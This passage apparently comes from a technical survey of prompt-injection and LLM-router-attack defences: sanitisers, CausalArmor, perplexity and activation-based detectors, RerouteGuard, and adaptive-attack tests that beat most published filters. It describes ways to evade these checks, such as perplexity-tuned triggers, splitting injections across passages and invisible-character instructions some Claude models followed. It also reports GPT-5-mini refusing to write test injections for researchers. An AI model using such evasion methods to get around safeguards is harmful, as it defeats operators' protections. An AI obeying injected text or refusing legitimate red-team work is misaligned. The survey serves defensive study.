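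1. Give the document to a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with an order to do whatever the document tells it to do.
2. Let the model produce one token, and record the attention weight that each token of the document received.
3. In each layer of the network, average the weights over the layer's attention heads, which compute them in parallel. Take the highest of these averages as the token's score.
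4. Smooth the scores along the text, find the peaks, and group peaks that lie close together.
5. Delete the group with the highest peak if it exceeds a threshold. Repeat up to five times, in case there are several injections.

The main model then receives the shortened document and the user's real request.

The attacker faces a dilemma, because wording that makes a model more likely to obey also tends to attract more attention in step 2. The results support this. The researchers hid instructions in documents of roughly 4,000 to 20,000 tokens, including research papers, government reports, news and code. Against Llama 3.1 8B, a combination of standard tricks succeeded 27% to 97% of the time, depending on the type of document, but at most 1% of the time after cleaning. Injections with a tuned suffix succeeded 82% to 100% of the time before cleaning and at most 2% after. Against GPT-5, the standard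 tricks succeeded mainly in code completion, where cleaning cut the success rate from 68% to zero.

The method deleted less than one token on average from clean documents, and the scores for the users' tasks didn't change. Under attack, it found 90% of the injected tokens, and 80% of the tokens it deleted were injected. Deleting the other 20%, which were harmless, affected code completion most. The code completion score was 0.42 without an attack and 0.35 to 0.40 after an attack and cleaning.

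In most of these tests, an attack counted as successful only if the model's answer began with the attacker's text. Datta and colleagues criticise that rule because a model can do the user's task first and the attacker's afterwards. The recovery in task scores suggests this was rare here but doesn't rule it out.

Geng and colleagues tried six attacks designed to get past the cleaning. One told the model to do nothing if it saw the order from step 1, but this is itself an instruction, so it also draws attention. Another put ten meaningless letters between each pair of tokens to break up the peaks, and two used suffixes tuned to attract less attention. The six attacks succeeded between 35% and 82% of the time without cleaning, and at most 4% of the time with it.

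In these six tests, the same small model cleaned the document and answered the user. The dilemma is weaker when the main model is more capable than the cleaner, because an attacker can look for instructions that only the main model follows. For example, some Claude models with tools decoded and followed instructions written in invisible characters. A small model that has no tools and outputs a single token might process those characters like any other text.

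### Cleaning only before a risky action

An agent may read dozens of documents before it does anything that could cause harm. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, therefore wait until the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message or writing a file. They then estimate how much each part of the input contributed to that proposal. If Y is the proposed action, C the whole input and X one part of it, the influence of X is:

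Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

In an invented example, an agent summarising reviews proposes to email a file to a stranger. The probability of that action is 0.5 with the full input, 0.4 without the user's request and 0.001 without one particular review. The request has an influence of log(0.5/0.4) = 0.2 and the review has an influence of log(0.5/0.001) = 6.2, so the action clearly comes from the review.

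CausalArmor flags a document if its influence exceeds that of the user's request by more than a margin the operator sets (zero by default). A language model then cleans the flagged document. The system also replaces the reasoning the agent wrote after that document with a placeholder, and the agent chooses its action again. The probabilities needed to measure influence are often unavailable from commercial models, so Kim and colleagues computed them with Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model.

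Hiding the agent's old reasoning was necessary. In one test, a user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a landlord's notice, which contained an injected demand for a payment. The cleaner removed the demand, but the agent had already written a plan to pay and followed it. Across all tests on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace, attacks succeeded 1.75% of the time with the old reasoning left in and 0.29% with it hidden.

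The next table compares CausalArmor with PromptArmor (2025), in which a language model checks every tool result and deletes injected instructions. Each attack success range covers three styles of injection.

| Agent | Tasks done without attack: no defence / PromptArmor / CausalArmor | Attack success: no defence / PromptArmor / CausalArmor |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54% / 41% / 56% | 7–32% / 0–0.6% / 0.4–0.6% |
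| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% / 74% / 82% | 2–19% / 0% / 0–0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% / 77% / 87% | 5–9% / 0.1–0.3% / 0–0.1% |

The two methods stopped attacks about equally well, but CausalArmor did less damage to ordinary work. When there was no attack, it took 22% to 30% longer than an undefended agent, while PromptArmor took roughly twice as long. CausalArmor still reduced the usefulness of the two stronger agents by six or seven percentage points, though Kim and colleagues describe usefulness as close to that of an undefended agent. For Gemini 3 Pro, CausalArmor lowered the attack success rate by about the same amount.

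One likely cause is that harmless actions can also depend more on a document than on the request. If a user writes "pay this bill", the amount and account number come from the bill. Removing the bill makes that exact payment almost impossible to predict, so the bill can influence the action more than the request does, even when there is no attack.

A harder test used DoomArena, where a hostile language model follows the conversation between a customer and a shop's agent and rewrites the product data in response. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 89% of the time without a defence and 3.7% of the time with CausalArmor. When there was no attack, CausalArmor reduced the share of tasks completed from 74% to 71%. The attacker did not tune its text against the influence scores.

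An attacker might put the same instruction in two documents. Removing either one would leave the other in place, so each could appear to have little influence. Kim and colleagues concede that someone could spread an attack over several passages, and they suggest testing passages in groups. They also argue that spreading an attack this way is hard in natural language, because one passage usually has to trigger the action.

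They prove an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds during a task:

chance of success ≤ T × M × e^−(β + γ)

T is the number of steps, M is the number of harmful actions available, β is how strongly the agent prefers the right action once the document is removed, and γ is how strongly the cleaned document favours the right action over a harmful one. With ten steps, five harmful actions and β + γ = 10, the limit is 0.2%. With β + γ = 3, it is 2.5, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The proof assumes that the cleaning works (γ is positive), so it isn't evidence that the cleaning works.

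### Asking a language model to delete instructions

CausalArmor determines when to clean and uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to do the cleaning. The prompt contains the user's request, the name of the tool and the suspect text, along with instructions to remove any commands meant to override the request, keep the relevant facts and return only the cleaned text.

How well this works depends heavily on the model and the document. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the cleaner, PromptArmor let through less than 1% of attacks on AgentDojo. Geng and colleagues built their own version with GPT-4o and tested it on long documents. Between 24% and 75% of standard injections still worked, as did at least 80% of those with a tuned suffix. Datta and colleagues used a model with eight billion parameters on short documents, and 13% to 58% of attacks got through. All three teams were comparing PromptArmor with their own method,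 so they had little reason to make it work as well as possible.

The cleaner that caught more injections also did more harm to clean material. GPT-4o left scores on clean long documents unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which caught nearly everything, also removed things the AgentDojo agents needed and lowered their scores by 12 to 16 percentage points.

### Attacks on the sanitiser

A language model that cleans hostile text has to read it, so it can follow the same injected instructions as the model it protects. The paraphrasing model, for example, carried out most of the injected tasks. A hijacked cleaner without tools can't send email, but it writes the text that the agent reads next, which the operator now regards as clean.

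The three removal methods handle this differently. Datta and colleagues chose a classifier that produces only scores, so it can't carry out an instruction, but it is still exposed to the other kind of attack, in which someone tunes text against a score. Geng and colleagues let their cleaner obey injected instructions but keep only its attention weights, so the one token it outputs never reaches the main model. Kim and colleagues use a model that writes text. They don't claim that it withstands every disguise, and they recommend combining CausalArmor with other controls, such as asking the user to confirm risky actions. An operator can also replace the cleaner with a better one as models improve.

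An attacker can exploit deletion. SONAR's algorithm, as published, deletes everything between the first and last marked sentences to avoid leaving fragments of an attack. A removal firm with bad reviews could post one suspicious sentence above the complaints and another below them. SONAR would delete both sentences and probably most of the complaints, and the user would get a summary of what was left.

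### Why a query is harder to clean than a document

All three removal methods are designed for indirect injection, as is the one by Zhong and colleagues, which also uses attention to find injected tokens. Geng and colleagues state the underlying assumption that a document serves as data and generally wouldn't contain instructions. This is mostly true of the reports and news articles in their tests, but less true of a recipe or software manual, where a model told to do whatever the text says would pay attention to the steps the user wants to know about.

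A user's query consists largely of instructions. The office worker's request, for example, is to find the cheapest of three removal quotes and put the moving date in the calendar. If an operator ran PISanitizer on it, the model in step 1 would concentrate on the words "find" and "put", and the program might delete the request. Geng and colleagues saw a similar problem when they replaced the order in step 1 with the user's real question. The score on clean documents fell from 0.59 to 0.42, because the model attended to the passages needed for the answer and the program deleted them.

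SONAR would need a trusted instruction to compare the query with, and the only one available is the operator's system prompt. A general assistant's prompt might contain little more than an instruction to help the user, which is compatible with nearly any request, including a harmful one. SONAR would still delete at least one sentence from any query with two or more. CausalArmor compares documents with the user's request, so it would treat hostile text inside the request as part of what the user asked for.

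Cleaning becomes possible if the application can tell which part of a query the user typed. The program could store a passage pasted from a website separately and treat it as a document, trusting only the typed words as instructions. This would help in the case Greshake and colleagues describe, where a user unknowingly copies an injected instruction. It does not protect against a user who types the hostile text, and users often paste text they want the model to act on, such as a colleague's list of changes to a report.

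A router needs less than this, because it only has to estimate how hard the task is. An operator could have a small model restate each query in one plain sentence and let the router score that. This would probably remove scrambled triggers, with the added cost and lost accuracy already described. Readable triggers are harder to filter out. A request for a careful step-by-step analysis is a good reason to use the strong model if the user wants one, but it is an attack if the user adds it to a trivial question to get an expensive answer cheaply. The words are the same in both cases, so no rule for deleting text can separate them.

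## Detecting and blocking hostile queries before routing

A detector doesn't alter the queries it passes, so it avoids the damage that rewriting and deletion do to honest ones, but it will flag some honest queries by mistake. It also has to be cheap. Shafran and colleagues point out that an operator gains nothing from a router if checking a query costs about as much as running the strong model.

### Perplexity filtering

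Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model gives each token a probability, p, based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

If a language model gives every token in a query a probability of 1/20, the query's perplexity is 20, the same as if each token were drawn from 20 equally likely ones. In 2023, Alon and Kamfonas proposed using perplexity to detect hostile prompts. The operator computes the perplexity of some trusted queries, sets a threshold above most of those values and flags any query that exceeds it. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, is good enough for this, so the check takes very little compute.

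A scrambled trigger raises perplexity because its tokens are very unlikely to follow one another. Suppose a question has 40 tokens with a typical probability of 1/20, and the trigger adds ten tokens with a typical probability of 1/5,000. The perplexity rises from 20 to 60. If the question has 200 tokens, the same trigger raises the perplexity only to 26, because the formula averages over the whole text. Jain and colleagues dealt with this by splitting a prompt into short windows and checking each one separately.

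Shafran and colleagues tested the basic filter on school-maths problems. At a threshold of 55, it caught 97% of queries containing one trigger for the similarity-weighted router and wrongly flagged 3% of queries without it. Results for other triggers and benchmarks were similar.

Zhang and colleagues got much worse results from the same kind of filter because they set the threshold at 223.59, the highest value among a selection of normal queries. The table gives average perplexities from their study. The last column is calculated from their reported accuracy scores.

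| Questions | No trigger | Scrambled trigger | Readable opening | Scrambled triggers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 26.5 | 74.4 | 32.5 | 0% |
| School maths | 38.6 | 113.0 | 44.4 | About 5% |
| Open-ended | 49.2 | 330.8 | 51.7 | About 36% |

A threshold of 223.59 lets nearly every scrambled trigger through on the maths problems, where 55 would have caught most of them. But 55 is only slightly above the average for ordinary open-ended questions, so it would probably flag many of those. No single threshold suits an operator whose users ask all kinds of questions. Even 223.59 was too low for some traffic, since the reported accuracy on a larger set of everyday questions implies that the filter flagged about 14% of the legitimate ones.

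No threshold helps against readable openings, which hardly change the perplexity. The filter caught none of them on any set of questions.

### Triggers tuned to look normal

An attacker can also keep using tuned tokens and add perplexity to the search. Shafran and colleagues changed the quantity that the search maximises from the router's score, S(c‖x), to:

S(c‖x) − 0.01 × |perplexity of c − ρ|

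Here c is the trigger, x is the query and ρ is the average perplexity of 100 ordinary maths problems. A trigger whose perplexity is 100 away from the target ρ loses a full point, which the router's score can't make up for because it lies between 0 and 1. A trigger only 5 away loses 0.05, so the search can mainly optimise the score. The target has to be a typical value instead of the lowest possible one, because minimising perplexity can make the trigger less surprising than normal queries, which also makes it stand out.

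In the example where the threshold of 55 had caught 97% of triggered queries, it now caught none. The triggers still worked on most queries, as these average upgrade rates show:

| Router | Open-ended: before / after | Multiple choice: before / after | School maths: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 100% / 100% | 90% / 59% | 98% / 70% |
| Matrix factorisation | 100% / 98% | 78% / 74% | 100% / 98% |
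| BERT classifier | 100% / 98% | 100% / 66% | 100% / 88% |
| LLM scorer | 73% / 51% | 95% / 89% | 94% / 81% |

The average over all twelve combinations fell from 94% to 81%. An attacker who avoids the filter therefore loses some of the benefit, mainly on multiple-choice questions, but keeps most of it.

The drop from 97% to zero comes from a single trigger and threshold, so the AUC is a fairer summary. Here it is the chance that a random query with a trigger has a higher perplexity than a random query without one, which is 0.5 for a useless filter and 1 for a perfect one. Over ten triggers per router, the average AUC was 0.66 to 0.71 on maths problems and 0.50 to 0.55 on the other two benchmarks. On the maths problems, the filter could still catch some triggers, but only by also flagging many honest queries. Splitting the query into windows should not help much, because the search makes the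 perplexity of the trigger itself look normal.

An operator could instead ask a capable language model whether each query looks natural. Shafran and colleagues consider this impractical because it requires an extra model call, and they cite work suggesting that attackers can also tune triggers to look natural to such a judge.

### Detectors built on embeddings

A classifier trained on embeddings of hostile and harmless prompts has more information than a perplexity filter, because an embedding represents a query with hundreds of numbers instead of one. Ayub and Majumdar (2024) tested this idea in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, and believe they were the first to do so. They collected 467,057 different prompts from public datasets, about 24% of them malicious, and embedded each one with three models. They trained three standard kinds of classifier on 80%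 of the prompts and tested them on the rest.

A two-dimensional plot of the embeddings showed malicious and harmless prompts overlapping, with no clear boundary. This is unsurprising, since embedding models group texts by meaning, and an attack can be about anything. The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Using embeddings from OpenAI, it had an AUC of 0.764. Three existing detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.53 on the same test, hardly better than chance.

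The paper also reports a precision of 0.867 and a recall of 0.870 for the random forest. The classifier can't have caught 87% of the malicious prompts, which is what that recall would usually mean. The precision, recall and AUC are consistent if the first two are weighted averages over the malicious and harmless prompts and the AUC was calculated from the final yes-or-no labels. In that case, the classifier caught about 56% of the malicious prompts and wrongly flagged about 4% of the harmless ones.

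Even that result applies only to attacks similar to those in the training data. Before deduplication, about 97% of the prompts came from one dataset, and the random split put similar prompts in both the training and test sets. Ayub and Majumdar didn't test the classifier on attacks from a different source.

### Detectors built on a model's internal activations

A language model trained to follow instructions has to represent somewhere in its network whether a text contains any. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, built a detector on this idea:

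1. Give the suspect text to Llama 3.1 8B as if it were a user's message.
2. Run the model over the text once, without generating a reply.
3. Take the internal state at the last token from one chosen layer. This is a list of 4,096 numbers, h, which draws on all the earlier tokens.
4. Compute 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where w and b are values learned in training, and flag the text if the result exceeds 0.5.

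Only w and b need training, a total of 4,097 values. Zou and colleagues trained them on 10,000 clean passages and 10,000 with an inserted instruction, then chose the layer that worked best on held-out examples. No layer worked well in a version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training, which supports the idea that the signal comes from learning to follow instructions.

They compared PIShield with eight other detectors on short and long documents. The averages for five of the nine were:

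| Detector | Method | Harmless texts flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Classifier on internal activations | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Prompt Guard | Fine-tuned text classifier from Meta | 40.3% | 8.7% |
| PromptArmor | Asks a language model | 1.3% | 45.9% |
| Attention Tracker | Measures shifts in attention | 32.8% | 55.3% |
| PIGuard | Fine-tuned text classifier | 0.7% | 70.2% |

Attention Tracker measures whether a model's attention moves away from the trusted instruction. It flagged no short harmless texts but almost all long ones, a difference that its average does not show. PIShield took 0.03 seconds per text, while PromptArmor took about a second.

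Zou and colleagues also tested an attacker who had full access to the detector and tuned each injection for 100 rounds, both to look clean and to produce the desired reply. PIShield still missed at most 2% of these injections. Zou and colleagues suggest that the two aims conflict, because wording that makes a model obey also makes the text look like an instruction. That may be right, but the attack may also have failed because it used only one method and a short search.

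#### Performance on unfamiliar attacks

PIShield did much worse on another team's data. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested the released version on 8,002 examples, including injections that stay dormant until some condition is met. PIShield caught 78% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 48% of the harmless texts, an overall accuracy of 65%. It caught the same share of dormant injections as of ordinary ones, so the dormant ones don't explain the poor result. Zou and colleagues had warned that harmless instructions inside a document could cause false positives, which may explain some of the errors.

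The researchers then kept Llama unchanged and retrained only the 4,097 values on their own training examples. On the test examples, the AUC rose from 0.74 to more than 0.999. The internal state therefore already contained the necessary information, but the boundary learned from the original training data was in the wrong place for the new data. Retraining two larger text classifiers, PIGuard and Prompt Guard 2, worked less well. Both learned to associate Wikipedia text with attacks and flagged 39% and 47% of harmless Wikipedia passages, compared with 0.3% for the retrained PIShield.

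An operator can thus adapt such a detector with little effort, but first needs labelled examples of the attacks, which don't exist for an attack that nobody has noticed. The operator also has to fit the classifier separately for each language model. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted PIShield to two other models, using 850 pairs of clean and injected prompts for each, and selected layer 24 in Qwen and layer 20 in Gemma.

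The released version of PIShield is poorly suited to screening queries before they reach a router. It detects instructions in text that shouldn't contain any, but a user's query is normally an instruction, so it would probably flag a large share of legitimate queries. It could also miss scrambled router triggers, which contain no instruction, so a router needs a detector trained on triggers.

### How RerouteGuard works

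Zhang and colleagues found that queries with triggers form a tight cluster in the LLM scorer's internal representations. They built RerouteGuard to detect that kind of pattern with a separate small encoder, XLM-RoBERTa-base. RerouteGuard takes two queries and estimates the probability that one is normal and the other contains a trigger, whereas an ordinary classifier labels one query at a time.

To train it, they started with 11,557 questions that all four RouteLLM routers scored as easy, because an attacker trying to raise costs would add triggers to those. They also made 50 triggers with each of three methods: the random search by Shafran and colleagues, and the gradient-based search and readable openings by Lin and colleagues. They set aside some questions and triggers for testing, then trained the detector as follows:

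1. Put a randomly chosen trigger in front of each question to make a hostile version.
2. Form pairs of queries. Label a pair 0 if both queries are normal or both are hostile, and 1 if one of each is present.
3. In about half of the mixed pairs, use the same question with and without the trigger. These are the hardest pairs, because the trigger is the only difference.
4. Run both queries through the same encoder to get two embeddings, a and b.
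5. Give a small classifier both embeddings, the absolute differences between their entries and the products of their entries. It outputs the probability that the pair is mixed.
6. Adjust the encoder and classifier to reduce the training loss, and repeat.

The training loss is:

loss = 0.65 × pair loss + 0.35 × contrastive loss

The pair loss is large when the classifier gives a high probability to the wrong label. The contrastive loss applies to the embeddings themselves. For an embedding i and another embedding j of the same class, it is roughly:

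−log( e^(sim(i, j)/t) / Σₖ wₖ e^(sim(i, k)/t) )

In this formula, sim is cosine similarity, t is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss, and the sum runs over the embeddings being compared with i. The loss falls when i moves closer to its own class and further from the other class. The weights wₖ are larger for mixed pairs that the detector gets wrong.

When a new query arrives, RerouteGuard pairs it with four known normal queries from the training data. Each pair with a probability above 0.5 counts as a vote that the new query is hostile, and the system blocks the query if it gets more than two votes. Suppose a question about pension plans gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2. It gets one vote and passes. If the same question has a trigger in front, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.8, 0.97 and 0.4. It then gets three votes, and the system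 blocks it.

Training the detector on pairs of queries matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues also trained it to label single queries. This version worked on open-ended questions like those in its training data, but it flagged about 86% of honest multiple-choice questions and practically all honest maths problems. It had apparently learned what its normal training questions looked like and treated everything else as hostile. A detector trained on pairs should be less likely to treat an unusual subject as a sign of attack, because its training data includes many pairs of normal questions about different things.

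### How well RerouteGuard detects triggers

RerouteGuard's accuracy was 99% or 100% for every attack method on four sets of questions, each half honest and half with triggers. On the large set of everyday questions, it cut the upgrade rate from 86–100% to zero on all four routers. A check takes 0.009 seconds, less than any of the routers takes to score a query.

The false positive rate is less certain. Zhang and colleagues give the average as below 2.5% in their introduction and below 4% in their conclusion, while accuracies that round to 100% would imply about 1% or less. The maths and multiple-choice tests used only 100 honest questions each, so a detector that flagged none of the 100 could still have a true false positive rate as high as 3%.

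In another test, RerouteGuard correctly labelled 96% of 11,421 legitimate questions that all four routers had scored as hard. The other 4% are serious mistakes, because operators pay for a strong model to answer questions like these.

The triggers in the tests were new to the detector, but they were generated by the same three methods as the training triggers and always came before the question. Near-perfect detection therefore shows that RerouteGuard recognises new examples of the attack types it was trained on. None of the test sets included the harmful prompts from the team's safety experiments, where a changed route can do the most damage.

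No published study appears to have tested RerouteGuard on R2A, the attack by Tang and colleagues that learns from a router's choices. R2A differs from RerouteGuard's training examples because its tokens come from a different search and it puts up to 30 of them after the question. RerouteGuard cuts off its input after 256 tokens, so in a longer query it might process only the question while a router with a longer limit also processes the suffix. An operator could fix this by checking long queries in overlapping pieces, though each extra piece adds another chance of a false positive.

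#### Triggers tuned against RerouteGuard

Zhang and colleagues ran two tests in which the attacker also tried to avoid detection. In the first, a random search maximised the router's score minus half of RerouteGuard's estimated probability that the trigger was hostile. None of the resulting triggers got past RerouteGuard. However, the search gave it only the trigger, and in use it receives the trigger and the question together. A trigger that looks harmless alone may not look harmless in front of a question, so this test was easier for the detector than it should have been.

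The second test used gradients from both the router and the detector, and scored the trigger together with real questions. With RerouteGuard in place, the share of queries that reached the strong model was 26% on matrix factorisation, 27% on similarity-weighted ranking, 31% on the LLM scorer and 32% on the BERT classifier. Without the detector, it was 86% to 99%. RerouteGuard still stopped about two-thirds of this attack, but it had stopped all queries with triggers designed without the detector in mind. An attacker whose query is blocked could resend it with another trigger of this kind, unless the operator limits repeated attempts.

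### General-purpose filters on router triggers

Operators may already run a safety filter and hope that it also stops router attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested two such filters from Meta. Prompt Guard sorts prompts into harmless text, injections and jailbreaks. Llama Guard 3 checks for unsafe content.

Prompt Guard flagged almost every query, with or without a trigger. With this filter, upgrade rates fell to about 4%, but only because hardly anything reached the router. Zhang and colleagues counted both the injection and the jailbreak label as hostile. The injection label is meant for instructions inside documents, so it applies to many ordinary requests, and counting only jailbreaks might have caused fewer false alarms. Zou and colleagues found a lower false positive rate of 40%, but it ranged from 10% to 93% depending on the dataset.

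Llama Guard performed at chance, with accuracies between 44% and 58%. It flagged roughly half of the school-maths problems, whether or not they had a trigger of ten odd tokens in front. Neither version is unsafe content, so the filter should have passed both, and a fault in the test set-up seems possible.

A majority vote among the four routers also failed. The triggers moved 99% to 100% of queries to the strong model, because triggers tuned on one router often work on the others.

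### When most queries are honest

All of these tests used far more hostile queries than a real service is likely to receive. If r is the share of queries that are hostile, d is the share of those that the detector catches and f is its false positive rate, then:

share of blocked queries that are hostile = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

Suppose one query in 1,000 is hostile, the detector catches every one, and f is 2.5%. Out of 100,000 queries, the detector blocks all 100 hostile ones and about 2,498 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 3.8% of the blocked queries are hostile. In the next table, detection is still perfect, but the share of hostile queries and f vary.

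| Hostile queries | False positive rate | Hostile blocked per 100,000 | Honest blocked per 100,000 | Share of blocked queries that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% | 100 | 2,498 | 3.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 100 | 500 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 2.5% | 10,000 | 2,250 | 82% |
| 1 in 2 | 2.5% | 50,000 | 1,250 | 98% |

The last row matches the half-and-half mixture in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where the same detector looks nearly perfect.

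Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on how much damage a successful attack does. At the illustrative prices used earlier, a 1,000-token query costs 0.48 cents more to read with the strong model than with the weak one. Catching 100 such queries saves 48 cents, plus whatever the longer or more expensive answers would have cost, but the operator also turns away nearly 2,500 legitimate queries. If the attack instead gets harmful answers from a weak model, stopping 100 attacks may be worth much more.

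Sending flagged queries to the weak model is gentler than refusing them. If an honest query is flagged, the user gets a worse answer instead of none, or loses nothing if the query was going to the weak model anyway. But an attacker with a harmful request could easily get it flagged by adding a string of nonsense, and it would then go to the weak model, which refuses less often. An operator who uses this rule therefore needs a weak model that refuses harmful requests about as reliably as the strong one.

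### Whether to clean the text before or after detection

Cleaning can remove the evidence that a detector relies on. Paraphrasing usually drops a scrambled trigger, so a perplexity filter that runs afterwards detects nothing unusual. The trigger can no longer affect routing, but the operator doesn't learn of the attack. Partial cleaning is worse, because if a cleaner removes only the strangest characters of a trigger, the remaining tokens may still raise the router's score while looking normal enough to pass the filter.

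Whether a detector should run before or after character cleaning depends on what it measures. Perplexity filters should process the raw query, because odd characters and fragments can indicate an attack. Classifiers that rely on wording work better after cleaning, which restores telltale words that altered characters can hide. They should process the cleaned text, but only if the router and the chosen model receive the same version.

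RerouteGuard falls between these cases. Zhang and colleagues trained it on uncleaned queries, so an operator who cleans first should retrain it on cleaned ones and measure its false positives again. No published experiment appears to compare cleaning before detection with cleaning after it for router triggers.

Running a detector on both versions of a query and blocking it if either is flagged would catch more attacks, but it would also block more honest queries. Two checks, each with a false positive rate of 2.5%, could together flag up to 5% of honest queries. At that rate, if one query in 1,000 were hostile, only about 2% of the blocked queries would be hostile.

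Running the detector first would also make rewriting less expensive, because an operator could paraphrase only the flagged queries. The router would score the paraphrase, and the chosen model would still receive the original. With one hostile query in 1,000 and 2.5% false positives, the detector would send only about 2.6% of the traffic to the paraphrasing model. For an operator who splits traffic evenly, this would add about 0.2% to the bill, compared with about 8% if a small model read every query. An honest user whose query is flagged by mistake would still get an answer, though sometimes from the wrong model. Paraphrasing should work against scrambled triggers, but a readable opening could survive it even if RerouteGuard had correctly flagged the query.

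## Tests by attackers who know the defence

Most of the detection rates given so far were measured on attacks written before the test began. A real attacker can find out which defence an operator uses and keep changing the text until it gets through. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, and it usually succeeds far more often than a fixed one.

### Why a fixed list flatters a defence

Suppose a company trains a detector on 1,000 known injections, and it then catches 198 of 200 others from the same collection. This shows that the detector recognises injections like those in the collection. But an attacker with a copy of the detector can test 50 drafts in other styles and send one that it misses.

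A fixed list of attacks can also be too weak to test a defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran AgentDojo's standard attack on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. It never succeeded, with or without a defence, so even a useless defence would have appeared to stop every attack. A program that revised its injections after each failure succeeded in 75% of scenarios on the same undefended model.

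### What a fair test has to state

A success rate means little without a description of who the attacker is and what the attacker knows. *RATION* (2026), which presents an access-control system for agents, clearly defines an attacker who has the user's request, the list of tools and a description of the defence, and who sees what the agent did after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers have made the same assumption since the nineteenth century, because designs tend to leak.

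The test also needs a query budget, a limit on how many times the attacker may try text on the defended system. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) allows ten rounds. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 queries, and argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if someone can beat it with a day's work on a cluster of processors.

Finally, the test has to measure how much useful work the defence prevents, since a detector that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero. Researchers usually count how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) argues that such simple checks miss part of the loss.

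A test that meets all these conditions can still mislead if the attack is bad. *RAISED* (2026), which describes a training method for agents, reports trying an attack program on its defence. The program's score mostly stayed at zero, so it had nothing to learn from, and the paper does not count this as evidence of robustness. Hofer and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini sometimes refused to write injections, or wrote ones that warned the target not to trust them. Such problems affected about 47% of failed searches, and about 23% after Hofer and colleagues changed the model's instructions.

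### Twelve defences attacked again

*The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tests twelve published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. It attacks each defence with the method that seemed most likely to work. Every method repeats the same loop of proposing text, scoring the result and using the best attempts to propose more.

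In the search method, which resembles the one Hofer and colleagues used, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes eight new versions per round. In the reinforcement-learning method, the attacking model makes five attempts in each of 32 sessions, and training adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that scored well. The researchers used a gradient-based search on only one defence because they consider such searches unreliable against language models. They also recruited human attackers.

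| Family | Defence | How it works | Adaptive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks off part of the input with special delimiters | Over 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a prompt tuned to prevent harmful answers | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
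| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Does the same for agents | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | Detects hostile text | 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | Detects hostile text | 94% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Detects hostile text | 71% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | Detects hostile text | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a hidden key | Over 80% |
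| Secret knowledge | MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 95% |

RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks, and the others are mainly against injection. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about the same with no defence. Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo and the other four on three different benchmarks, so the rows can't be used to rank all twelve.

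MELON runs the agent a second time with only a summarising task. If this run produces the same tool calls as the first, MELON treats them as the result of injected text. Without any information about MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B. Given a description of the defence, it quickly found instructions that apply only when the model is doing the user's real task, and its success rate rose to 95%.

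For some defences, the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is smaller than the summary suggests. Nasr and colleagues mention rates as low as 1% for fixed attacks on the prompting defences, but on Gemini 2.5 Pro the fixed attack succeeded 28% of the time against Spotlighting and 21% against Prompt Sandwiching, so both were weak even against a fixed attack. The fixed test was most misleading for PIGuard and MELON, where adaptive attacks raised the success rate on Gemini from zero to 71% and 89% respectively.

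#### The four filters

The filtering results matter most to an operator who wants to clean or block text. In the next table, the first figure in each pair is for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the second is for GPT-5 Mini.

| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% / 72% | 30% / 0% | 100% / 75% | 13 / 58 |
| Protect AI | 39% / 42% | 15% / 0% | 90% / 81% | 30 / 81 |
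| PIGuard | 39% / 54% | 0% / 0% | 71% / 49% | 46 / 82 |
| PromptGuard | 72% / 77% | 26% / 0% | 94% / 75% | 21 / 45 |
| Model Armor | 59% / 61% | 28% / 0% | 90% / 56% | 22 / 76 |

PromptGuard barely disrupted ordinary work but did little to stop attacks. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent on Gemini completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it. An operator would probably want to tune PIGuard to flag fewer harmless texts, which could weaken its resistance. The median leaves out scenarios where the search failed, so it understates how much a filter slows attackers.

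The injections that got through usually looked like routine notes about a step the agent had to complete first. They contained nothing obviously hostile, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag many ordinary office messages. The attacker received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which is realistic for the three filters anyone can download but less realistic for Model Armor, which is Google's own service.

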